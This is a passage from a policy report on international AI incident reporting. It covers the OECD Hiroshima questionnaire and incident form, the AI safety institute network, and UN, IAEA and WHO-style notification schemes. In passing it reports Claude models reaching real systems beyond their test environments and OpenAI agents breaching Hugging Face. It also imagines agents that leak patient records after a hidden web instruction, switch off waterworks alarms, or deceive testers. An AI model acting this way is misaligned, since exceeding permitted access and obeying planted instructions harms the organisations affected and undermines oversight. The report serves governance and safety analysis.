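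Microsoft answered that it discloses incidents to the appropriate government agencies "when required", and OpenAI answered that it makes regulatory disclosures "where required". Both answers therefore depend on the law, which required very little in April 2025. Anthropic's answers contain no commitment to report incidents to a government. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic. It did find a promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. That notice would go only to the US government and would concern what the model can do, whether or not an incident had occurred.

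Although new laws have since changed what "required" means, these 2025 answers still show the limits of a voluntary questionnaire. Three of the world's leading developers answered in good faith, yet a reader in another country could not learn from their reports how many incidents any of them had had.

### What the analyses found

The OECD published its own analysis in September 2025, based on 20 submissions. Later OECD pages give the figure as 25, the number it had received by the end of that year. According to the OECD, many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and using AI tools to study how models behave. Larger technology firms tended to be further along. In a summary of the ten main findings, the OECD described approaches to identifying risk as very diverse and saw a "cultural shift towards voluntary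 transparency".

Twenty voluntary responses are a weak basis for that conclusion. Companies with good practices to report are more likely to fill in a public questionnaire, and the OECD could not check whether they did what they described. The analysis is better evidence of what companies consider good practice than of what happens when a system fails.

Bogen and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were more critical. They read 24 submissions, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models and one concentrated on its models, so the reports are hard to compare. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests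 but rarely gave results, and often did not distinguish existing practices from planned ones. The researchers also found that large developers, who face the most scrutiny and have the most to report, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already published.

They blamed part of this on the questions, many of which took the form "does your organization do X?" and were answered with a yes. They recommended separate guidance for developers and users of AI, a mix of fixed and open questions, more numbers, and a note of which parts an outsider had audited. Version 2.0 adopts the first two recommendations. It also has boxes where companies can name the metrics they use, though they can do this without disclosing the results.

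The researchers' overall verdict was still favorable. Companies told them that filling in the form had helped to clarify who was responsible for what and to expose gaps. Business customers can use the reports to compare suppliers, for example on how they handle bugs and incidents. These benefits go to companies, and the researchers found it less clear how policymakers were supposed to use the reports. They suggested that governments could consider them when buying AI systems.

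### The OECD's form for a single incident

Also in early 2025, the OECD published the common reporting framework for AI incidents, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal drew up. It has 29 fields for describing one event, and the facts could come from a company, hospital, regulator or member of the public. People easily confuse it with the Hiroshima framework because the names are similar, but the Hiroshima framework is a questionnaire that a company completes about once a year to describe its policies.

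The fields cover the event, the harm, and the people and sector affected. They also cover the data that went into the system, the model, and the task it was performing. Only some of the fields are mandatory.

| Subject of the fields | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| The event | Wrong dose on a tablet label; 3 March 2026; Porto, Portugal |
| The harm | Physical injury to one person, who spent two nights in hospital and recovered |
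| People affected | A customer aged 71; other customers with handwritten prescriptions may be at risk |
| Economic setting | Health care; the software runs in all 140 of the chain's pharmacies |
| Data and input | Photographs of handwritten prescriptions |
| The AI model | Product name and version 4.2; the pharmacy does not know which model it is built on |
| Task and output | Reads handwriting and prints labels; printed "10 mg" for "1.0 mg"; a pharmacist can correct the label |
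| Other information | Copy of the label; two similar errors that staff caught in February |

A health regulator in Brazil could use this form to search for the product by name, find out which Brazilian pharmacies run version 4.2 and ask them to check labels by hand. The regulator would miss any other product built on the same model, because the pharmacy could not identify the model. The supplier could identify it, so a good system would send the form to the supplier before sending it abroad. The common format also lets governments add up cases. If ten governments described the harm in the same categories, they could find out whether wrong doses were a Portuguese problem or a general one without first having to translate between ten different forms.

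The form settles none of the questions the G7 code left open. It does not specify who should receive reports or when they are due. A country that adopts it can still choose which incidents to collect and need not share any of them. Perset and colleagues intended the form to fit different national laws, which probably made it easier for OECD members to accept.

No government is publicly known to have made the framework its official form for AI incidents. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, described the framework in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as a step towards compatible reporting worldwide, which would support both mandatory and voluntary reports through the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. But the monitor has continued to build its entries from news articles.

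For example, the OECD's September entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), records that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests between April and July, because Anthropic had misconfigured its test environments. An AI model wrote the summary, and a notice warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. A government could learn of the incident from the entry, but it would need a report from Anthropic, or from the authorities Anthropic had told, to find out whether any of the three organisations was in its own country or how the models got out of the test environments.

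The monitor is more useful for finding broad patterns. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it to identify emerging risks in synthetic media, privacy, cyberattacks and health.

### Did common questions have to come first?

An obvious criticism is that the G7 and the OECD have spent three years collecting descriptions of policies rather than incidents. A government that reads 60 company reports will find incidents to share only where a company has volunteered one, as Microsoft did with the stolen login details. Worse, ministers could conclude from the reports that somebody is already dealing with incident reporting.

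Defenders can answer that nobody can pool reports without agreeing on what to report. The OECD got dozens of governments to accept its definitions and fields without a treaty. The Hiroshima process also has 57 countries in its group of supporters, by Bogen and colleagues' count. OpenAI gave the argument for agreeing on what to report some support in September 2026, after its AI agents had filled a disused wiki with their own posts. The company said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues something its developer did not intend.

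The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a standard with deadlines and a recipient already exists for some incidents. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident fits none of these categories because it caused no breach or measurable harm. The argument for agreeing on definitions first is therefore strong for odd behavior that hasn't hurt anyone, but weak for incidents such as an injury that puts someone in hospital or the theft of a model.

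The history of cyber incidents is also evidence against waiting for common terms. National teams exchanged warnings for decades while classifying incidents differently, and UN members gave up on a common glossary but still opened their directory of contacts. An urgent warning about one product would need only the product's name, its version number and a plain description of the fault.

The OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire would be a poor channel for incident reports even if every developer completed it, because it is public, appears about once a year and excludes confidential material. It could still provide useful background if companies had to state how many incidents they recorded in the past year, how many they reported, and to which governments. These answers would reveal no trade secrets, and a government could use them to check whether it was hearing about the same incidents as other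 governments. The OECD's common reporting framework could be used to share incidents without any change in purpose. Any two governments could start using it now by agreeing which incidents to send and to whom.

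## The network of AI safety institutes as a channel, 2024 to 2026

Governments that agreed to exchange incident reports would each need an office that could understand them. The members of one international network already have such offices, which test advanced AI models and were mostly called AI safety institutes at first. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and ten members launched the network a year later. So far the members have used it to compare ways of testing models. They have published no procedure for sharing incident reports, and there is no public evidence that any member has sent one to another through the network.

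### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network's founding text is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which ten countries and the European Union agreed on 21 May 2024. It mentions incidents once, in a list of steps that the signatories "may" take together. These steps include "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" and sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate". The signatories did not commit to telling one another about incidents, and they did not specify what counts as an incident or who would do the monitoring.

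Digitalisation World's article *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* made the plan sound firmer by stating that the joint work "will include" monitoring incidents where they occur.

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The ten members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined the network, while Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, took part only through the EU. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), and the members chose three areas of work: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San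 Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reported more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content and results from a first joint test.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described its members as technical organisations in its mission statement (2024). According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), the members committed to share research findings, results of their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate", but the list does not include incidents.

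The network took on a narrower task after its members met in San Diego in December 2025. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

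### Why proposals keep returning to the institutes

Suppose a hospital in Osaka finds that the AI agent managing its appointments has copied patient records to an outside server. An ordinary regulator could pass on little more than the hospital's account. Japan's AI safety institute could run the same version of the agent several hundred times in a closed test environment, and might find that it copies records in one run out of eighty, always after reading a web page with a certain hidden instruction. It could then send the version, the trigger and the failure rate to the British institute, which could repeat the test. This would partly address the problem that AI incident reports are harder for a foreign government to check than the address of a malicious server.

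Few other public bodies have staff who can do this. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, describes how institutes recruited technical staff and opened offices in cities such as San Francisco to find them. The institutes also have working relationships with developers. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with it on tests. An institute with these ties can ask a company what went wrong. It may even see the failure first, since GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists government evaluators among the sources from which the public learned of recent incidents with AI agents.

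The small membership also helps, because an official can stay in direct contact with nine counterparts more easily than with the whole UN. Chatham House argues more generally that governments in an AI crisis should use existing technical networks, whose members already know each other and meet regularly. Tonga's experience with its health system in 2025 fits this argument.

### What the proposals would have members share

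Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* how members could share information. They thought members could share definitions of AI incidents at little risk. They wanted secure protocols for exchanging sensitive technical details, and pointed to how the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, helps national financial intelligence units exchange information. They also suggested that a more formal network could later have a central clearing house to handle information for all members. They did not propose a form for reporting individual incidents or a deadline.

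Thurnherr's proposal is more specific about incidents and more cautious. Before sharing anything, the American or British institute would ask how much proprietary or sensitive material it contained, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. Definitions of incidents pass both tests, so Thurnherr would have the institutes share them by default. The proposal would keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers out of the network, because they could show a thief where a company's defences are weak. Two institutes that trust each other might still exchange these reports, and less detailed versions might go to all members.

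If thieves copied a model from a Californian developer, for example, the American institute might tell only the British one how they got in. All ten members could receive a shorter notice with the date of the theft and a rough description of what the model can do. That would give them time to prepare for misuse without helping other thieves. But Thurnherr sets no time limit, and such a notice becomes less useful each day. Members would probably need to agree on its contents before a theft.

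*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's website that draws on a report by The Future Society, a think tank, proposes a rapid international response to AI failures and breaches, with protocols for sharing data, evaluating systems jointly and communicating in an emergency. It doesn't specify how many hours "rapid" means. The article also compares three kinds of secretariat. One that rotates among members spreads influence but loses institutional memory at each handover, while a permanent one in a single country is more stable but may favour its host. A secretariat inside the UN or OECD could reach countries without an AI safety institute, but its procedures would be slower. This last option looks worst for urgent warnings, though it might suit a store of past incidents for governments to consult.

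Other proposals give the institutes a smaller or vaguer role. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers, institutes and government departments to coordinate better across borders when people can no longer restrain an AI system. It also finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so it is unclear when an institute would have to contact its counterparts.

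The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports on a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of national institutes, held in London in December 2025. One recommendation was that multilateral bodies develop or encourage shared incident repositories. The session did not assign this job to the network, and the recommendations were not a consensus. The undated brief *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* proposes the only firm deadline, 48 hours, and would link the American institute with a Chinese counterpart outside the network.

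### Test results are not incident reports

The members' documented exchanges have been about testing. They have run at least three joint exercises. The third was on AI agents, with Singapore leading the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading the half on cybersecurity. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names four Australian organisations that contributed, including a private security firm and a university institute.

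In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement on how to run evaluations. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the questions they had not settled, including what information evaluators should share or withhold. A fuller guide followed in July, when the members met again in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers topics such as making results comparable and keeping proper logs, and the members will address agents next. Neither AISI account mentions incidents.

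A joint test measures what a model does under conditions the testers choose. If an agent gives away customers' data in 3 of 100 trials, the institutes learn that it has a weakness, but not whether any bank has lost data. A bank's incident report would establish the loss, but usually not the failure rate. Governments need both kinds of information, and if members began sending incident reports, the network's common testing methods would make the reports easier to check.

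Sometimes a test becomes an incident, as when Claude models got out of Anthropic's test environments. If this happened during one of the network's joint exercises, the institute in charge would have an incident to report, but the network has no published rule on whom the institute should tell.

The criteria for incident reporting in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include an official reporting channel, formal arrangements for sharing incident information among institutions, and records that somebody received reports and acted on them. The network's public documents show none of these. Members may talk privately, and officials who have run tests together probably do. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks information and incident sharing second in importance on its agenda for the field, describes failures and lessons as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently,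 if at all".

### Obstacles, and how far the replies go

The American and British institutes depend on companies' goodwill for much of what they know. Thurnherr warns that a company that loses trust in an institute may stop sharing information with it unless the law requires it to. The EU AI Office, also a member of the network, is in a stronger position because it enforces the AI Act. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. European officials may therefore hold reports that American companies had no duty to file at home. Elsewhere, a regulator with legal powers could collect the reports and have the institute check them and alert its counterparts.

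Because the group includes an enforcer, a developer that tells the British institute about a near miss may fear that EU regulators will quickly learn of it. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about sharing groups applies here too. Adan and colleagues also expect companies to be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if the results will be passed on.

Originator control would help, since the British institute could share the near miss on condition that nobody passed it on. A short, fixed list of what an institute may send abroad would also help, and developers could accept it when they sign a testing agreement. Canada's institute has argued for a similar approach to evaluations, with openness about purpose and method but not about material such as datasets on chemical weapons and details of how to defeat safeguards. An incident notice could likewise give the model's version and the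 type of failure but omit the prompt that caused it. A company could still refuse the terms, and an institute without legal powers would have to accept that.

The institutes' turn towards security is a more recent problem. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has dropped "AI Safety Institute" from the name of its industry consortium and now directs the group towards innovation and adoption.

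According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI) chose a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design the process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. This is the American change that matters most for incident sharing, because if the reports go to the defence department, CAISI staff may not have seen them when a foreign institute asks.

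Defenders of the change can point out that security agencies are used to sharing secrets with allies. Adan and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive evaluation methods to institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence, as Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States do through the Five Eyes alliance. Incident reports could be restricted in the same way. This arrangement would work well for a stolen model, but it would exclude Kenya, and it would do little for the Osaka hospital if nobody classed the leak as a national security matter.

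The institutes also differ widely in capacity. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, put the British institute's funding at £100 million, secured until 2030, and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/25. Many governments cannot fund safety work at that scale.

*Safer together* suggests that institutes specialise, some in incident response and others in testing, but warns that a partner may stop cooperating when politics change. Shared software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform, makes it easier to repeat someone else's test. A government does not need a laboratory to act on a warning. Kenya's officials, for example, could tell hospitals to switch off a faulty agent if they received a one-page notice about it.

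Agreements between pairs of institutes avoid several of these difficulties because each pair can set its own terms. CSIS describes a memorandum between the American and British institutes from April 2024, an American dialogue with the EU AI Office on evaluation tools, and British partnerships with Canada and France. It presents these as cooperation on safety and testing, and mentions no duty to report incidents. Connecting ten members in pairs would also take 45 separate agreements, and the members with the least to offer would probably wait longest for theirs.

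An agreement among the network's ten members would not cover China, which attended the Bletchley summit but, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted, was not a founding member. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers. That could help with testing methods, but a university centre cannot speak for the Chinese government when a Chinese company's AI agent is found in a foreign power grid. The United States and China have since agreed on a separate channel.

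Even a member of the network, such as Singapore, may prefer another forum. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot on 28 October 2026 at a virtual leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Norway does not belong to the network, and Finland takes part only through the EU. Wong may have wanted to address heads of government because they can order their ministries to share reports, which an institute's technical staff cannot do.

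## Proposals for a UN or IAEA-style agency that receives incident reports

People who want a global agency to receive AI incident reports usually point to one or both of two sets of binding international rules that require states to warn others about dangers that begin within their borders. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005 after an outbreak of SARS, a deadly lung disease. Binding international rules are harder to undo than a prime minister's order to share incident reports, which the next prime minister can cancel.

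| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety | A case of one of four listed diseases, or any event that meets two of four tests |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Recipient | The countries that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO |
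| What others may learn | Anything the sender has not given in confidence | What other governments need in order to respond, at first in confidence |
| If a state stays silent | No penalty; other parties can start a dispute, but states may opt out of binding rulings | No penalty; WHO can question the state about reports from other sources and may alert other governments |

### Notice of a nuclear accident

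The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation set off alarms that morning at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. IAEA members adopted the convention five months after the explosion.

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains the full text of the convention's 17 articles. A state must give notice when radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and the release may reach another country in amounts that matter for safety. The state where the accident happened judges whether these conditions are met. The duty covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste, transport and radioactive sources in medicine and industry. It does not cover nuclear weapons, though states may report accidents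 with them voluntarily. States also do not have to report a reactor that operators shut down just in time, so the convention leaves out most near misses.

The state then reports in two stages. Its first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident, and the IAEA forwards it to its members at once. The state promptly follows with what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather that will carry it and the measures taken to protect people, and it sends updates as the emergency develops. The IAEA passes these details to any member that asks. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all hours. An AI treaty could use almost the same sequence.

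The convention sets no penalty for failing to give notice. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other state opted out when it joined. But it can do so only after a year of failed negotiations, when the notice would be too late to serve as a warning.

Compliance with the convention has been mixed. Japan informed the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the March 2011 earthquake. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists used weather data to trace the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel. Russia denied that its plant was the source, and no state reported a release. This was not necessarily a breach, because the convention covers only releases that could affect safety in other countries, and the amounts that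 reached them were too small to endanger anyone. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate of compliance, and nobody can count the accidents that states hid successfully.

### The 24-hour rule for disease

When SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, international rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China first reported the outbreak to WHO in February 2003. The 2005 revision of those rules therefore had to cover diseases that nobody had yet identified.

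The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* uses a short list and a set of questions to determine what a state must report. A state must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, including those with unknown causes, officials ask whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The state must report the event if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes.

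The questions work well for AI. For example, an AI agent managing pumps at a French waterworks might switch off the alarms to save electricity. If waterworks in Morocco used the same agent, France would have to report the fault because it was unexpected and could recur in Morocco, even if nobody had yet drunk unsafe water. A list of incidents that states must always report, such as the theft of a frontier model, would also save time because officials would not have to debate whether each one was serious enough.

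The 24-hour deadline starts only when the state has finished its assessment. According to WHO (2023), national authorities should assess urgent events within 48 hours, but that limit appears in an annex. If a hospital alerted its health ministry on Monday morning, WHO might not hear until Thursday morning, even if everyone met their deadlines. According to a compilation from WHO (2023), India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding the 48-hour limit to the main article on notification, and Russia and Malaysia made a similar proposal. The article as amended in 2024, which the Council of the EU reproduces, still includes only the 24-hour limit.

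Each country also decides when the reporting period starts. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* sets the deadline for a listed disease at 24 hours after confirmation, and the health department must approve the notice before it is sent. Officials may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before then. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could wait weeks for the developer to confirm the cause of an incident.

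WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) allow it to act even when a government stays silent. Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from other sources, such as the press or doctors abroad. It then asks the state to verify them, and the state must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to work with WHO and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments. According to WHO's 2023 figures, its staff detected about 1,000 relevant signals in an average month, flagged 40 for its emergency programme and recorded 35 new events. They posted about ten on a restricted site for governments and five in public.

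Information from other sources mattered in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government to verify it on 1 January and received information on 3 January, a day later than the rule allows for a first reply. Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

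### The UN advisory body's retreat from an incident function

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, came closest to proposing an AI version of these rules. Its interim report of December 2023 listed seven functions for international institutions, the sixth of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. For reporting, the members suggested learning from the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and WHO's on disease surveillance. They did not say which institution would perform this function, and left open whether binding rules would eventually be necessary.

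The advisory body's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), kept the same guiding principles, according to GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). But the UN report reduced the incident function to one agenda item for a proposed policy dialogue. It recommended that governments meet twice a year and voluntarily share significant incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond".

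Under that threshold, the same breach could qualify in Barbados but not in Germany, because it might overwhelm only the Barbadian authorities. The theft of a powerful model would not qualify until someone used it to cause more trouble than officials could handle. The threshold suits a discussion of how governments cope with emergencies, but meetings every six months are too infrequent for timely warnings.

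The advisory body also recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General. The office's proposed tasks did not include collecting incident reports. The members suggested that companies and civil society could take part in policy workshops to help work out thresholds for reporting incidents. They left monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response for a time when the risks might justify a stronger institution.

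They gave practical reasons for this caution, including the difficulty of building large international institutions. They also wanted to include the 118 countries that had joined none of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. A light arrangement is easier for those countries to accept, but it also requires very little of the few states where frontier developers are based.

### Agency designs and treaty texts

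Academic designs for an international AI agency mostly concern standards and compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers four kinds of institution. One would build expert consensus on the risks of advanced AI, and could use incident reports as evidence. Another would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, and could use incident reports to identify standards that had failed.

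*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system that would put more pressure on states. An international organisation would certify countries whose national regulators met international standards, and those regulators would deal with companies. Other countries could refuse imports made with AI from an uncertified country. If the standards included prompt incident notification, a government that hid incidents could lose access to markets. Neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations contain such a penalty. The threat might not work against a country whose AI everyone else wants to buy.

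Treaty texts vary just as much. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, requires its parties to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in companies. An incident could fall under that clause, but the convention sets no deadline for sharing it and creates no office to receive reports. It also excludes national defence. A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in 2025 would go much further by limiting the computing power used to train models and placing large stocks of AI chips under international monitoring. It aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence, so its inspectors would look for forbidden training and might never hear about other incidents, such as a faulty AI agent at a waterworks.

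### What the UN panel and dialogue can do

The UN General Assembly took up two of the advisory body's ideas in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research and publish reports that inform policy without prescribing it. They can study incidents that are already public but have no power to demand records from companies or governments.

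The two-day dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). On the same day, the panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Governments can describe incidents at the dialogue but are not required to. It meets once a year, half as often as the advisory body recommended, so a government that discovered a dangerous fault the week after the Geneva session would have to wait until the following summer to raise it there.

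The audience would also discourage governments from reporting frankly. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Global Issues, 2026) describes technology companies, academics and civil society taking part alongside governments. Their presence helps a general debate, but a government would be unlikely to explain in front of them how someone had defeated a model's safeguards.

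The dialogue is more useful for identifying whom to contact in an AI emergency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Those countries could name contacts, as many have done for cyber incidents, without giving the UN any new powers.

### Singapore's proposals and Guterres's one-year target

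On 26 September 2026, two months after the Geneva session, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves the details for later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also suggested an international institution to set common technical standards, with the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. He thought it was too late to halt AI development and argued that shared rules would let countries move faster with confidence.

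On 12 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). An auditor could compare a company's internal log of failures with the reports it filed, which would make hiding an incident riskier. But the watchdog would need the right to enter companies in other countries, including the United States and China. Later that month, Wong separately proposed an incident-reporting pilot, which was a much smaller step.

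At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). By including near misses, he went further than the nuclear convention does. UN News listed elements of the framework, such as common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation, but they do not include a duty to report incidents, and Guterres named no body to receive reports.

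UN News also described the request more modestly, as a call to "begin discussions". The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He can propose a framework but cannot oblige states to negotiate one. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to continue pressing them to do so.

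Setting up an international system for AI incident reports within a year is possible but optimistic. States wrote the nuclear convention in five months, but a disaster had just happened and an agency was ready to run the system. The UN's directory of cyber contacts, which is much simpler, took eleven years from first suggestion to opening.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that this should be a condition of buying the models. Once warned of an incident, a small country without its own AI laboratory could find a kill switch more useful than a detailed report on the cause.

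### Radiation leaves traces that an AI failure may not

Sweden discovered without Soviet cooperation that a reactor had released radiation. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a radioactive cloud, and a government that expects its neighbours to detect an accident has less reason to hide it. But if an AI model deceives its testers, or an employee finds that someone has copied its weights, there may be nothing outside the company for foreign governments to detect. The developer's own government may not know either, so an AI version of the convention would depend on national laws that require companies to report incidents.

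Governments would also struggle to agree on how serious an AI incident was, because there is no standard unit for measuring one as there is for radiation. After a nuclear accident, forecasters can predict which countries a radioactive cloud will reach. For an AI fault, the best equivalent is the developer's customer list. It could be more precise than a forecast, because it would show exactly which waterworks use a faulty agent, but only if the company handed it over.

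One reply is that many AI incidents do leave traces abroad, such as log entries in a foreign network that an agent has broken into. A treaty could begin with incidents whose effects cross borders, as the nuclear convention does. But such a treaty would leave out failures that companies catch in testing, when there is still time to prevent harm.

Disease reporting is a better model for those early failures. The first patients with a new virus may also be in one hospital that outsiders cannot inspect, and WHO often learns about them from someone other than the government. An AI agency could take tips from employees, researchers, customers and the institutes that test models, and ask the government concerned to respond within 24 hours. The OECD's incident monitor already gathers news reports, but it has no right to question governments. Giving it that right would cost much less than building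 an inspectorate. The agency would still learn little about a failure if everyone who knew of it kept quiet, and it would probably receive more tips about companies in open societies than from countries that punish leaks.

Other proposals would rely on inspection. The phrase "an IAEA for AI" blurs this with the agency's job of receiving accident reports under the 1986 convention, which gives it no right to inspect anything. Its inspectors work under separate agreements, mainly to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Counting uranium for this purpose would not reveal a broken cooling pump. The partial equivalent for AI would be to count the chips in data centres, which are large and use a great deal of electricity. This could help to reveal a secret training run, but not that an agent had switched off the alarms at a waterworks.

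Countries can also create some of the missing measurements themselves. The nuclear convention allows a state without nuclear activities to ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system if its neighbour has an active nuclear programme and has not joined the convention. Similarly, a country without a frontier developer could test foreign models. The UN's scientific panel made a similar recommendation in a November 2026 brief, which highlights the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find where they are unsafe. For example, a health ministry that tested a medical chatbot in a Caribbean creole might find dangerous advice that the developer's English tests had missed, and could then send an incident report to the developer's country.

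## Why governments withhold: reciprocity, free-riding and security fears

The Caribbean health ministry would have good reason to send its report, because it wants the chatbot fixed and has no company of its own to protect. The developer's government may already know of a dozen similar failures, but if it shared them, the developer could lose customers and rivals could learn where the model is weak. Any scheme for pooling incident reports has to give that government a reason to share them.

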